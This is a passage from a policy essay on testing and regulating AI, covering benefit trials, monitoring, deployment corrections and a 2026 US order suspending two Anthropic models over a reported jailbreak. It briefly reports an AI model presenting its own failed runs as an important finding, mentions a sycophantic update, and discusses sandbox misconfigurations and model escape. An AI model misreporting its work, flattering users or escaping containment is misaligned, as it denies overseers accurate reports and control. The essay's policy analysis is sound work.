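Firms in that model can stop only once, and permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety measures improve at a steady rate. Self-interested firms may then advance only as fast as safety improves, even without government rules. This restraint is easier to sustain when the risk of disaster is higher and safety improves faster. It is harder when firms can temporarily hide their newest internal AI models, because a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed.

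Firms in both models know the size of the risk from the start, so neither model shows what happens when rivals are also learning about it. Competition probably strengthens the case for a rule that applies to every firm. Society would learn less from a speed limit on one developer, and get less protection from it, if another developer could ignore it.

### Safety research

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer, not only to learn how dangerous it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to let a bad technology become good over time, and find that an adjustable speed limit is still the best rule. But in their model, the technology still improves by itself at a given rate.

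The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that safety knowledge comes from research and that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling but can delay AI development by at most 12 months, because a rival might otherwise catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Researchers would need to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety.

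Development at full speed takes 18 months in this scenario, so the company has 30 months in all. That might be enough, but the company also has to build the model in that time. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The assumptions are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so the numbers only illustrate how much depends on the quality of the research.

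A company can also expand safety research without slowing development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety researchers, while more capable models still arrive on their original dates. In the same kind of scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The remaining risk is enormous, but the reduction comes from neither waiting nor wider deployment. A regulator who imposes a delay without asking who will do research during it may gain very little.

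### Harms that nobody can observe

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone will recognise a disaster when it happens. Gans assumes that if a harmful technology is used at full scale, the harm will certainly become apparent by the end of the first period. In both models, the absence of observed harm is therefore evidence that the technology is safe. That inference is reasonable if the harm would be an explosion, but much less so if it would be a small increase in a common illness.

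If only half of the possible disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's example were visible, the chance that the technology is harmful would be about 12% after 40 years without a visible disaster, instead of 3%. It would never fall below 11%, however long people waited, because seeing no disasters is not evidence against harms that nobody would notice.

Wider use doesn't necessarily teach society more. If the dosing agent raised the share of patients who have a stroke from 5% to 5.5%, no single doctor would notice. Hospitals could detect the difference by comparing thousands of the agent's patients with similar patients whose doses pharmacists still set. But once every hospital had switched to the agent, no such patients would be left to compare.

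## Whether benefit can be measured before wide use

The benefit of an AI system is easiest to measure while many people still work without it. Researchers in Sweden did this for breast screening in the largest trial of AI in cancer screening so far.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to either this double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software first rated the images by risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones with suspicious areas marked. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

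The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers only had to rule out an increase of more than 20%, rather than show a reduction, because a programme might want the AI just to save radiologists' time. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

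| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers than those without it, a statistically significant difference, and raised no more false alarms. Their reading workload was also 44% lower in interim results from 2023.

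In the trial, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out a 20% increase but falls far short of showing that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer nonetheless reports the 12% as a reduction, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls it clinically relevant. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a drop of that size, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as they had.

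The table also shows that radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, so many of the other 65 were probably tumours that would have surfaced after those two years or not at all. Finding a tumour early may save a woman's life, but if it would never have surfaced, she is treated for something that would not have hurt her. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell the two kinds apart, and the researchers have not yet measured long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

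The full results came almost five years after the first woman joined, but interim results for the first 80,033 women came much sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was good evidence that detection hadn't fallen. A health authority that mainly wanted to reduce its radiologists' workload could have made a reasonable decision in 2023, while one that wanted fewer interval cancers would have had to wait for the full results.

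### When impressions and scores mislead

Asking the radiologists whether the AI helped would have been much quicker, but people can be badly wrong about this, as METR found with programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI.

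Becker and colleagues found that the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Those tools are now obsolete, and METR has tried to repeat the measurement. In August 2025 it began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

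METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers wouldn't take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Lower pay probably made this worse, since METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also worked on other things while their AI agents ran, so METR couldn't measure exactly how long each task took.

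The refusals are some evidence of benefit, since people rarely fight to keep a useless tool. But the developers in the first trial also liked the AI tools that were slowing them down. The more practical lesson is that such trials are easier to run early. In early 2025 METR could still find programmers willing to work without AI, but a year later it had trouble finding enough of them.

Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the first one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week may report a large gain in speed, even though the chart hardly matters to the project.

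METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

Computer records are more objective than memory, but they can still overstate AI's benefit. METR (2026) used logs of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a programming agent, to estimate that they finished the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people give an agent the jobs that suit it. If AI does a fifth of someone's work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, that fifth takes 90% less time, but the whole week's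 work takes only 18% less.

Benchmark scores, which developers publish with every new model, can mislead buyers in another way. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks each, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research report (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

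In that October test, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because someone has to find and fix the other 35%. GPT-6 Astra, for example, limited output so tightly in one experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

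Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so leading the index did not mean that a model could do the job unaided.

Epoch is one small organisation judging its own kind of work, and it tested whether models could replace staff, which is harder than helping them. It already uses AI to make some of its basic charts. A benefit test should therefore measure the arrangement people will use, which for the dosing agent includes the doctor who approves its doses.

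### Why AI is hard to trial

The most obvious difficulty is that AI products can change before a trial of them ends. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the Swedish software as Transpara version 1.7.0. A hospital that buys it today may well get a later version that no trial has covered. General-purpose models change even faster. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by mid-November Epoch had tested both 5.1 and 5.2. A six-month trial of a dosing agent built on the June model would have ended with that model two versions out of date.

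A new version of a model is usually better on average, but a hospital worries about the cases where it is worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o update looked like an improvement in testing but turned out to be sycophantic.

Results also depend on who uses the system. The Swedish radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and used one type of X-ray machine. Without AI, they called back 2.0% of women for further tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers about 116,000 cases from five other screening services, where the first human reader called back 5.5%. The AI was consistently accurate across all five. For every 1,000 women, it found about 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and called back ten more women. In the Swedish interim results, the AI group had one more cancer found and two more women called back per 1,000.

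These studies used AI differently, so their figures don't show which software is better. The figures are still a reason for a hospital not to assume it will get Sweden's results. If the hospital has too few staff to examine the extra women, the AI could lengthen the queue for everyone.

Whether a trial shows a benefit also depends on whose outcomes researchers count. Suppose the dosing agent increases time in the safe range by 4 percentage points for 90% of patients but reduces it by 10 points for the 10% with weak kidneys. The average gain is 2.6 points, so a test based on averages would record an improvement even though the agent harmed one patient in ten. Researchers can analyze the kidney patients separately, but to measure the effect on them as precisely as the overall effect, they need as many kidney patients as a trial of all patients would need in total. With ordinary recruitment,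 that makes the trial ten times as large. The trial can be much smaller if researchers name the vulnerable groups in advance and recruit extra patients from them.

The harm may also fall outside the measured group. A hospital might save two hours a day with an AI tool that writes discharge letters, while the family doctors who receive those letters spend three hours a day correcting them. A regulator could require the hospital to count both.

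A general-purpose assistant is the hardest case because it has no single outcome to measure. One partial solution is to randomise access to the assistant instead of testing each use. METR suggests asking people how much payment they would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. Knowing they might lose the tools gives people a reason to answer carefully. The price would still reflect what the assistant is worth to its users or their employers, and would leave out harm to anyone else.

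### Letting the rollout supply the comparison

Hospitals rarely all start using a new system on the same day. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomize the order in which hospitals start, then compare those that have started with those still waiting. The Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination this way in the 1980s, when it was impractical to reach every infant at once.

Suppose 12 hospitals adopt the dosing agent in four groups of three, one group per quarter, starting in the second quarter. The table shows the percentage of time that their patients' clotting stays in the safe range. Bold figures are from quarters when the hospitals used the agent.

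| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | **65** | **66** | **67** | **68** |
| B | 64 | 65 | **70** | **71** | **72** |
| C | 62 | 63 | 64 | **69** | **70** |
| D | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | **74** |

In the second quarter, group A gained 5 points with the agent, while the groups without it each gained 1 because care was improving anyway. The difference of 4 points is the agent's effect, and the same comparison gives 4 again in the third and fourth quarters. This comparison isn't possible in the fifth quarter, because every hospital then has the agent. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 8 points, since the average rises from 63 in the first quarter to 71 in the last, but that rise includes the general improvement in care.

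Real results are less tidy, so researchers fit all the figures at once:

result = hospital's usual level + change common to that quarter + θ × agent + chance

Here "agent" is 1 when a hospital is using the agent and 0 when it isn't, and θ is the effect the researchers want to measure. If each hospital treats 100 new patients a quarter, and individual results have a standard deviation of 20 points as before, the standard error of θ is about 0.9 points. A measured gain of 4 points would then be clearly above zero, but it would still fail the benefit test for warfarin, which required a margin of 3 points after subtracting 1.96 standard errors, because 4 − 1.8 is only 2.2.

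Under these assumptions, the design needs about 3.3 times as many patients as a trial that randomises individual patients, partly because it has to separate the agent's effect from the general improvement. However, the hospitals that will use the agent were going to treat these patients anyway. Randomising whole hospitals also avoids asking a doctor to use the agent for one patient and ignore it for the next.

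Two weaknesses matter especially for AI. First, the calculation assumes that the agent works equally well from the first day, but doctors may need months to learn to use it, or may gradually stop checking it. Second, the schedule ends with every hospital using the agent, which could commit the country to a harmful one. Researchers therefore need a rule for halting the rollout, for example if serious bleeding rises in group A. They could also keep the agent out of a few hospitals for another two or three years, so that they could still detect a slow harm such as bone loss by comparing those hospitals with the rest.

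### Agreeing on updates in advance

A developer can't run a new 15-month trial for every update. Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers of medical software ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the product. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plan has to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what risks they bring. The product must keep its intended use. The EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale.

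For the dosing agent, the plan might let the developer retrain the software on data from new hospitals. Before each release, the developer would run the new version alongside the old one for two weeks, while doctors saw only the old version's proposals. If the two agreed on 98% of doses, specialists could examine the other 2%. This comparison wouldn't show how patients fare on the new doses, so the plan should also require the developer to release the update in a few hospitals first and restore the old version if clotting control worsened by more than a set amount.

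The developer should compare each new version with the one from the original trial, rather than with the previous version. If each version may be 1 point worse than the last, five updates could all pass and still leave patients 5 points worse off, which is more than they first gained from the agent.

A plan of this kind suits retraining and small corrections. But replacing the agent's language model with a new-generation one should require new evidence from patients, because the new model may make mistakes that nobody thought to test for. A smaller trial might be enough if the old results are still partly relevant.

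### Permission that runs out

A stepped-wedge rollout would suit the kind of provisional permission Germany gives its less risky health apps. The rollout above takes 15 months, so a regulator could permit the agent for 18 months, which would leave three months for the analysis.

Provisional permission risks becoming permanent. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on condition that the manufacturer ran another trial. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023, partly because the FDA's process for withdrawing it was lengthy. If the approval had lapsed automatically without a positive result, the manufacturer would have had a strong reason to finish the trial quickly.

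In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The same condition makes even more sense for AI. Unless researchers randomize the order in which hospitals start using an AI agent, eager hospitals will go first and reluctant ones last, and differences between their patients may look like effects of the agent. A year later, as METR found, few people may still be willing to do without it.

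An expiry date also means little unless the hospital has kept enough pharmacists to take the work back.

### Where a benefit test is practicable now

A regulator could reasonably require proof of benefit today for narrow uses in institutions that already record the results. Reading screening images is the clearest case, followed by drug dosing. Software that flags fraudulent insurance claims would also qualify, since the insurer can randomise which claims it screens and have investigators check a sample of the rest. All three uses have outcomes that appear within about a year and enough cases to measure them. The speed of development is a weak reason not to require proof here, because a rollout in random order takes little more time or money than one in any other order.

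The answer is less clear for office tools. A hospital could find out in a month whether its letter-writing software saves time by using it for a random half of the letters, timing the staff and having doctors check the results. Ruling out a rare but dangerous mistake would take many thousands of letters, so checking should continue even if the software passes. The best opportunity to test programming assistants has probably passed, but a company can still randomise which teams get the next version first and measure what it adds to the old one.

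No trial can measure the overall benefit of a chatbot that people use at home for whatever they like. Researchers can test one important use at a time, for example by comparing the chatbot's answers about warfarin with those from a pharmacist's helpline. But they have no agreed way to combine that result with the value of a recipe or the harm of bad marriage advice. A developer that uses its newest model to build the next one has the same problem. It could measure whether its researchers work faster, but the risk would be justified by benefits to everyone else, which would come, if at all, years after the decision.

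## Whether limits can be monitored and enforced

A regulator that approves an AI system after a trial usually attaches conditions, which protect patients only if somebody notices when a hospital breaks them. Suppose hospitals may use the warfarin agent only if a doctor approves each dose change. One hospital is short of doctors at weekends, so a clerk starts approving doses with a doctor's password.

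The developer's records show that the weekend approvals arrive within two seconds, but they don't show who gave them. The hospital's managers could find out by checking the rota, though they may not want to. The regulator can punish the hospital but may not hear about the clerk for years.

### Who can notice a breach

| | Developer | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | How every customer uses the hosted agent | Its own patients, staff and records | Evidence from many developers and hospitals, if it asks |
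| What it can't see | Who is at the keyboard, and what happens to the patients | Other hospitals, and changes inside the model | Anything that nobody recorded |
| What it can do | Verify accounts, slow down use, withdraw the agent | Retrain staff, or give the work back to the pharmacists | Demand information, inspect, suspend, fine |

The developer's checks get weaker with every company between it and the user. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, note that a developer can easily identify customers who pay it directly, but has more difficulty identifying people who reach its model through another company's product. If a software firm built the dosing agent on a rented language model, the model's developer might see only a single customer sending a million requests. The developer would need the firm to check its own customers and share what it finds.

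Monitoring for misuse also produces more alerts than people can investigate. Suppose a model gets 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are serious attempts at misuse. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 990 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones. Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so software has to decide what happens to most flagged requests. The response has to be mild, because almost everyone flagged is innocent.

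Developers need records to investigate the suspicious cases, but customers may not want them kept. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. It admits that this policy hurts its relationship with customers. A hospital would have particular reason to object because its requests contain medical records.

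The hospital's own duties are simpler. It should register each use, keep logs and name a person who is responsible for the agent and able to switch it off. The EU's AI Act will require much of this for high-risk systems. Deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. For the dosing agent, these duties would probably start in August 2028. The hospital is relied on to report its own failures, but an inspector can at least compare the logs with the rota.

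Regulators have the strongest powers and the least information. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether a fine deters anyone depends on the chance of detection:

fine needed > yearly gain from breaking the rule ÷ yearly chance of detection

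Regulators can deter breaches with much smaller fines if developers share information that exposes them. Suppose the hospital saves $400,000 a year by leaving doctors out. If the regulator inspects one hospital in 20 each year and always finds the breach, the fine has to exceed $8 million to deter it, which might close the hospital. If the developer had to send the regulator monthly summaries of approval times, and these exposed half of all breaches within a year, a fine of just over $800,000 would be enough.

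Limits on internal use are harder to check because the developer is also the deployer. If engineers ignored a waiting period and used a new model to build its successor, no customer would see it. The regulator would depend on whistleblowers or evaluators with access to the company's systems.

### What a developer can do after release

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment corrections" for the ways a developer can restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They sort these corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine.

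| Correction | What the developer could do to the dosing agent | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block the hospital with the clerk, or allow only hospitals on an approved list | Honest staff at a blocked hospital |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of dose changes per hour | Busy hospitals |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter out large dose increases, or stop the agent acting alone | Patients who need an unusual dose |
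| Restrict uses | Forbid dosing of children, or cut the agent's link to the pharmacy system | Hospitals that relied on that use |
| Shut down | Withdraw the agent from every hospital | Everyone who has no alternative ready |

The developer has to prepare most of this before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, the developer decides what would trigger a correction and who may order one. It writes the possibility of a correction into its contracts, so that a hospital can't claim a right to uninterrupted service. It also agrees on a fallback with each customer. For the hospital, the fallback is that pharmacists take over from the dosing agent.

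The second stage is monitoring, which draws on usage data, outside researchers and news reports. In the third stage, execution, staff apply the correction, tell customers and regulators, and help hospitals switch to the fallback. In the last stage, the developer repairs the fault, checks the repair, restores service and works out why it missed the problem. Some corrections should start automatically because software can fail before people have time to meet, but others need human judgement, especially when nobody foresaw the problem.

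One imagined case shows why a developer should decide in advance which customers to exempt from emergency limits. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour. AI agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now run continuously, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except a list of customers, such as emergency services, whose work would suffer. Without that list, it would have to either leave the attackers connected or disrupt emergency services.

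Shutting a model down completely is the easiest correction to carry out, but it is often the hardest to justify. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products come to rely on them. A company that acts early also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to offset these pressures, so enforcement by developers works best when somebody else can require it.

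### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government did insist in June 2026, ten days after promising a voluntary system. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test. Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners.

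According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the president had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and it created no rights enforceable in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone before midnight.

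The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. A US official confirmed only that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's head of AI policy, gave the fullest explanation, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the directive a last resort.

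Anthropic disputed almost all of this. It said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to every company, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no developer can make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

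Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that the jailbreak was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. If the results are right, the directive took away little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

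Officials couldn't be sure of that on a Friday afternoon. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export lawyer for Centre Law Group, finds the government's case persuasive for this reason. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical question later. This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days, but a weaker one for 18 days, because trying the same requests on other models should not take long.

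The two sides settled in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the restrictions, and Anthropic turned Fable back on the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not say what had been misaligned.

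Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. That summer, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only as a limited preview, after the government requested this without issuing a directive. A request lets a company choose a restriction it can apply, but leaves no formal decision for anyone to examine or challenge.

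A White House official confirmed to reporters that the voluntary framework was ready by 3 August but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### Fast to stop, slow to correct

The directive showed that a government can get a hosted model switched off worldwide in under seven hours, much faster than most product recalls. This was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. Correcting the directive took 18 days. Hospitals and security teams lose the model whether or not the government is right, so a government's power to suspend a model needs a fallback plan, just as a developer's shutdown does.

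The order was also far too broad for its purpose. Officials were worried about foreign attackers, but American programmers lost access too. Nationality was a poor basis for the limit because Anthropic couldn't observe it and attackers could get around it. R Street explains that an AI company knows its users by an email address and an internet address, and a user can disguise the internet address with cheap software. An American could also have passed Fable's answers to a foreigner without breaking the directive's terms.

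The clearance of 26 June was easier to apply because Anthropic could check a list of organisations. According to the wording quoted by Tech Policy Press, Anthropic needed no licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees". Similarly, a developer of the dosing agent can enforce "only these 50 hospitals" but not "only patients with healthy kidneys" unless it can see the blood tests.

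Commerce probably based the first version on nationality because it was using export law, which concerns foreigners and borders. A regulator with powers designed for AI could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique and limit security work on Fable until the filter was ready. Some companies may now start checking nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

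Secrecy made the limit less useful as well as less fair. If the jailbreak was dangerous and worked on other models, their developers needed to know about it. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. Because the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, some observers suspected that officials were punishing the company. Even a short public account of the danger and the required fix would have helped other developers and made the suspicion easier to test.

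Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the directive's legal backing is also novel and uncertain. The essay points out that Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June, relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from everywhere and named no such use. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Fable's users receive answers without getting the weights or source code, and regulators had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

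The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, and the restrictions ended a week later. Ordinary litigation is too slow to correct an order that lasts 18 days. A rule ending the suspension after, say, seven days unless officials showed a judge their evidence, in private if it was secret, would have forced a prompt hearing. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it uses a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress needs to set standards and a procedure.

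### Limits that failed

The directive worked in the narrow sense that nobody could use the models after Anthropic switched them off. Other limits failed during 2026 without anyone openly defying them. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, but unauthorised people got access through a vendor. A developer can vet a company thoroughly and still know little about its contractors or who has borrowed a password.

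This kind of failure and its partial remedies are familiar from ordinary computer security. The developer can issue credentials that expire within hours and work only on registered devices, and can require each partner to account for its vendors' use. It can also look for odd patterns, such as a vendor that suddenly works at night. None of these measures would prevent every breach, but they would help somebody notice one sooner. Early detection matters a great deal when someone has stolen access to a hosted model, because the developer can still cut them off.

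The other failures involved limits on where a model could act. In some of the 2026 security tests in which models entered real companies' systems, the testers' plans and instructions limited the model to a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, so the network did not enforce the limit.

Testers could check that a test environment is cut off from the internet by trying to reach an outside website from inside it before they start the model. They could also add a second barrier. If each barrier fails in one test out of 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one out of 10,000. But if the same engineer sets up both from the same faulty template, the second adds almost no protection. A hospital that lets its dosing agent only propose doses should likewise block the agent's account from placing orders, and have someone other than the installer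 test the block.

Members of Congress responded to an incident involving OpenAI by proposing more government power. In July, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). An August report said Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules address the more basic problem, because a shutdown power helps only after somebody notices that a model has escaped, and by then it may have done damage.

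### Open weights and foreign suppliers

A developer can make corrections only while it controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on such models would be "largely unenforceable." A domestic regulator may also have no practical way to question or fine a developer in another country.

A joint investigation published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A hospital might buy an American scheduling tool without learning that a Chinese model runs inside it.

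The committees examined three companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US-based provider's computers, including for a customer support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. The investigation found that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A regulator looking for contracts, accounts or payments to China would therefore have found nothing, though it could still have asked Airbnb which models it used.

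The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace than the equipment, and say that replacing a model can take months of work.

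The comparison is reasonable as a warning about delay, since a limit is harder to impose once thousands of products depend on what it forbids. It is weaker as a claim about control, because a downloaded model can run on an American server with no connection to China, and its developer can't switch it off from abroad. The committees raise a more serious concern, that a model might behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss, but buyers have some reason to worry about that with any model whose training they can't inspect.

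Open-weight models also shorten how long limits on other models can keep a capability from the public. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer found in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Zhipu was already on a US trade blacklist, but that list restricts what Americans can sell to a company and doesn't stop people from downloading its models.

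Those months still help defenders. After that, limiting one company's model no longer keeps the ability from attackers, and protection depends on how well hospitals, banks and power companies have secured their systems.

### Comparing the remedies

Licensing the deployer would close much of the gap for legitimate institutions. A health authority could require a licence for any hospital that uses AI to set drug doses, whichever model it uses. The conditions might include a named responsible person, logs, regular inspection and enough pharmacists to resume the work. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and inspectors already visit them. They could examine a dosing agent built on a Chinese open model just as easily as one built on Claude. Licensing suits the same narrow, consequential uses as the benefit test, because it would do nothing about a criminal or a person at home and would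 be a heavy burden on a small firm that only wants help with its emails.

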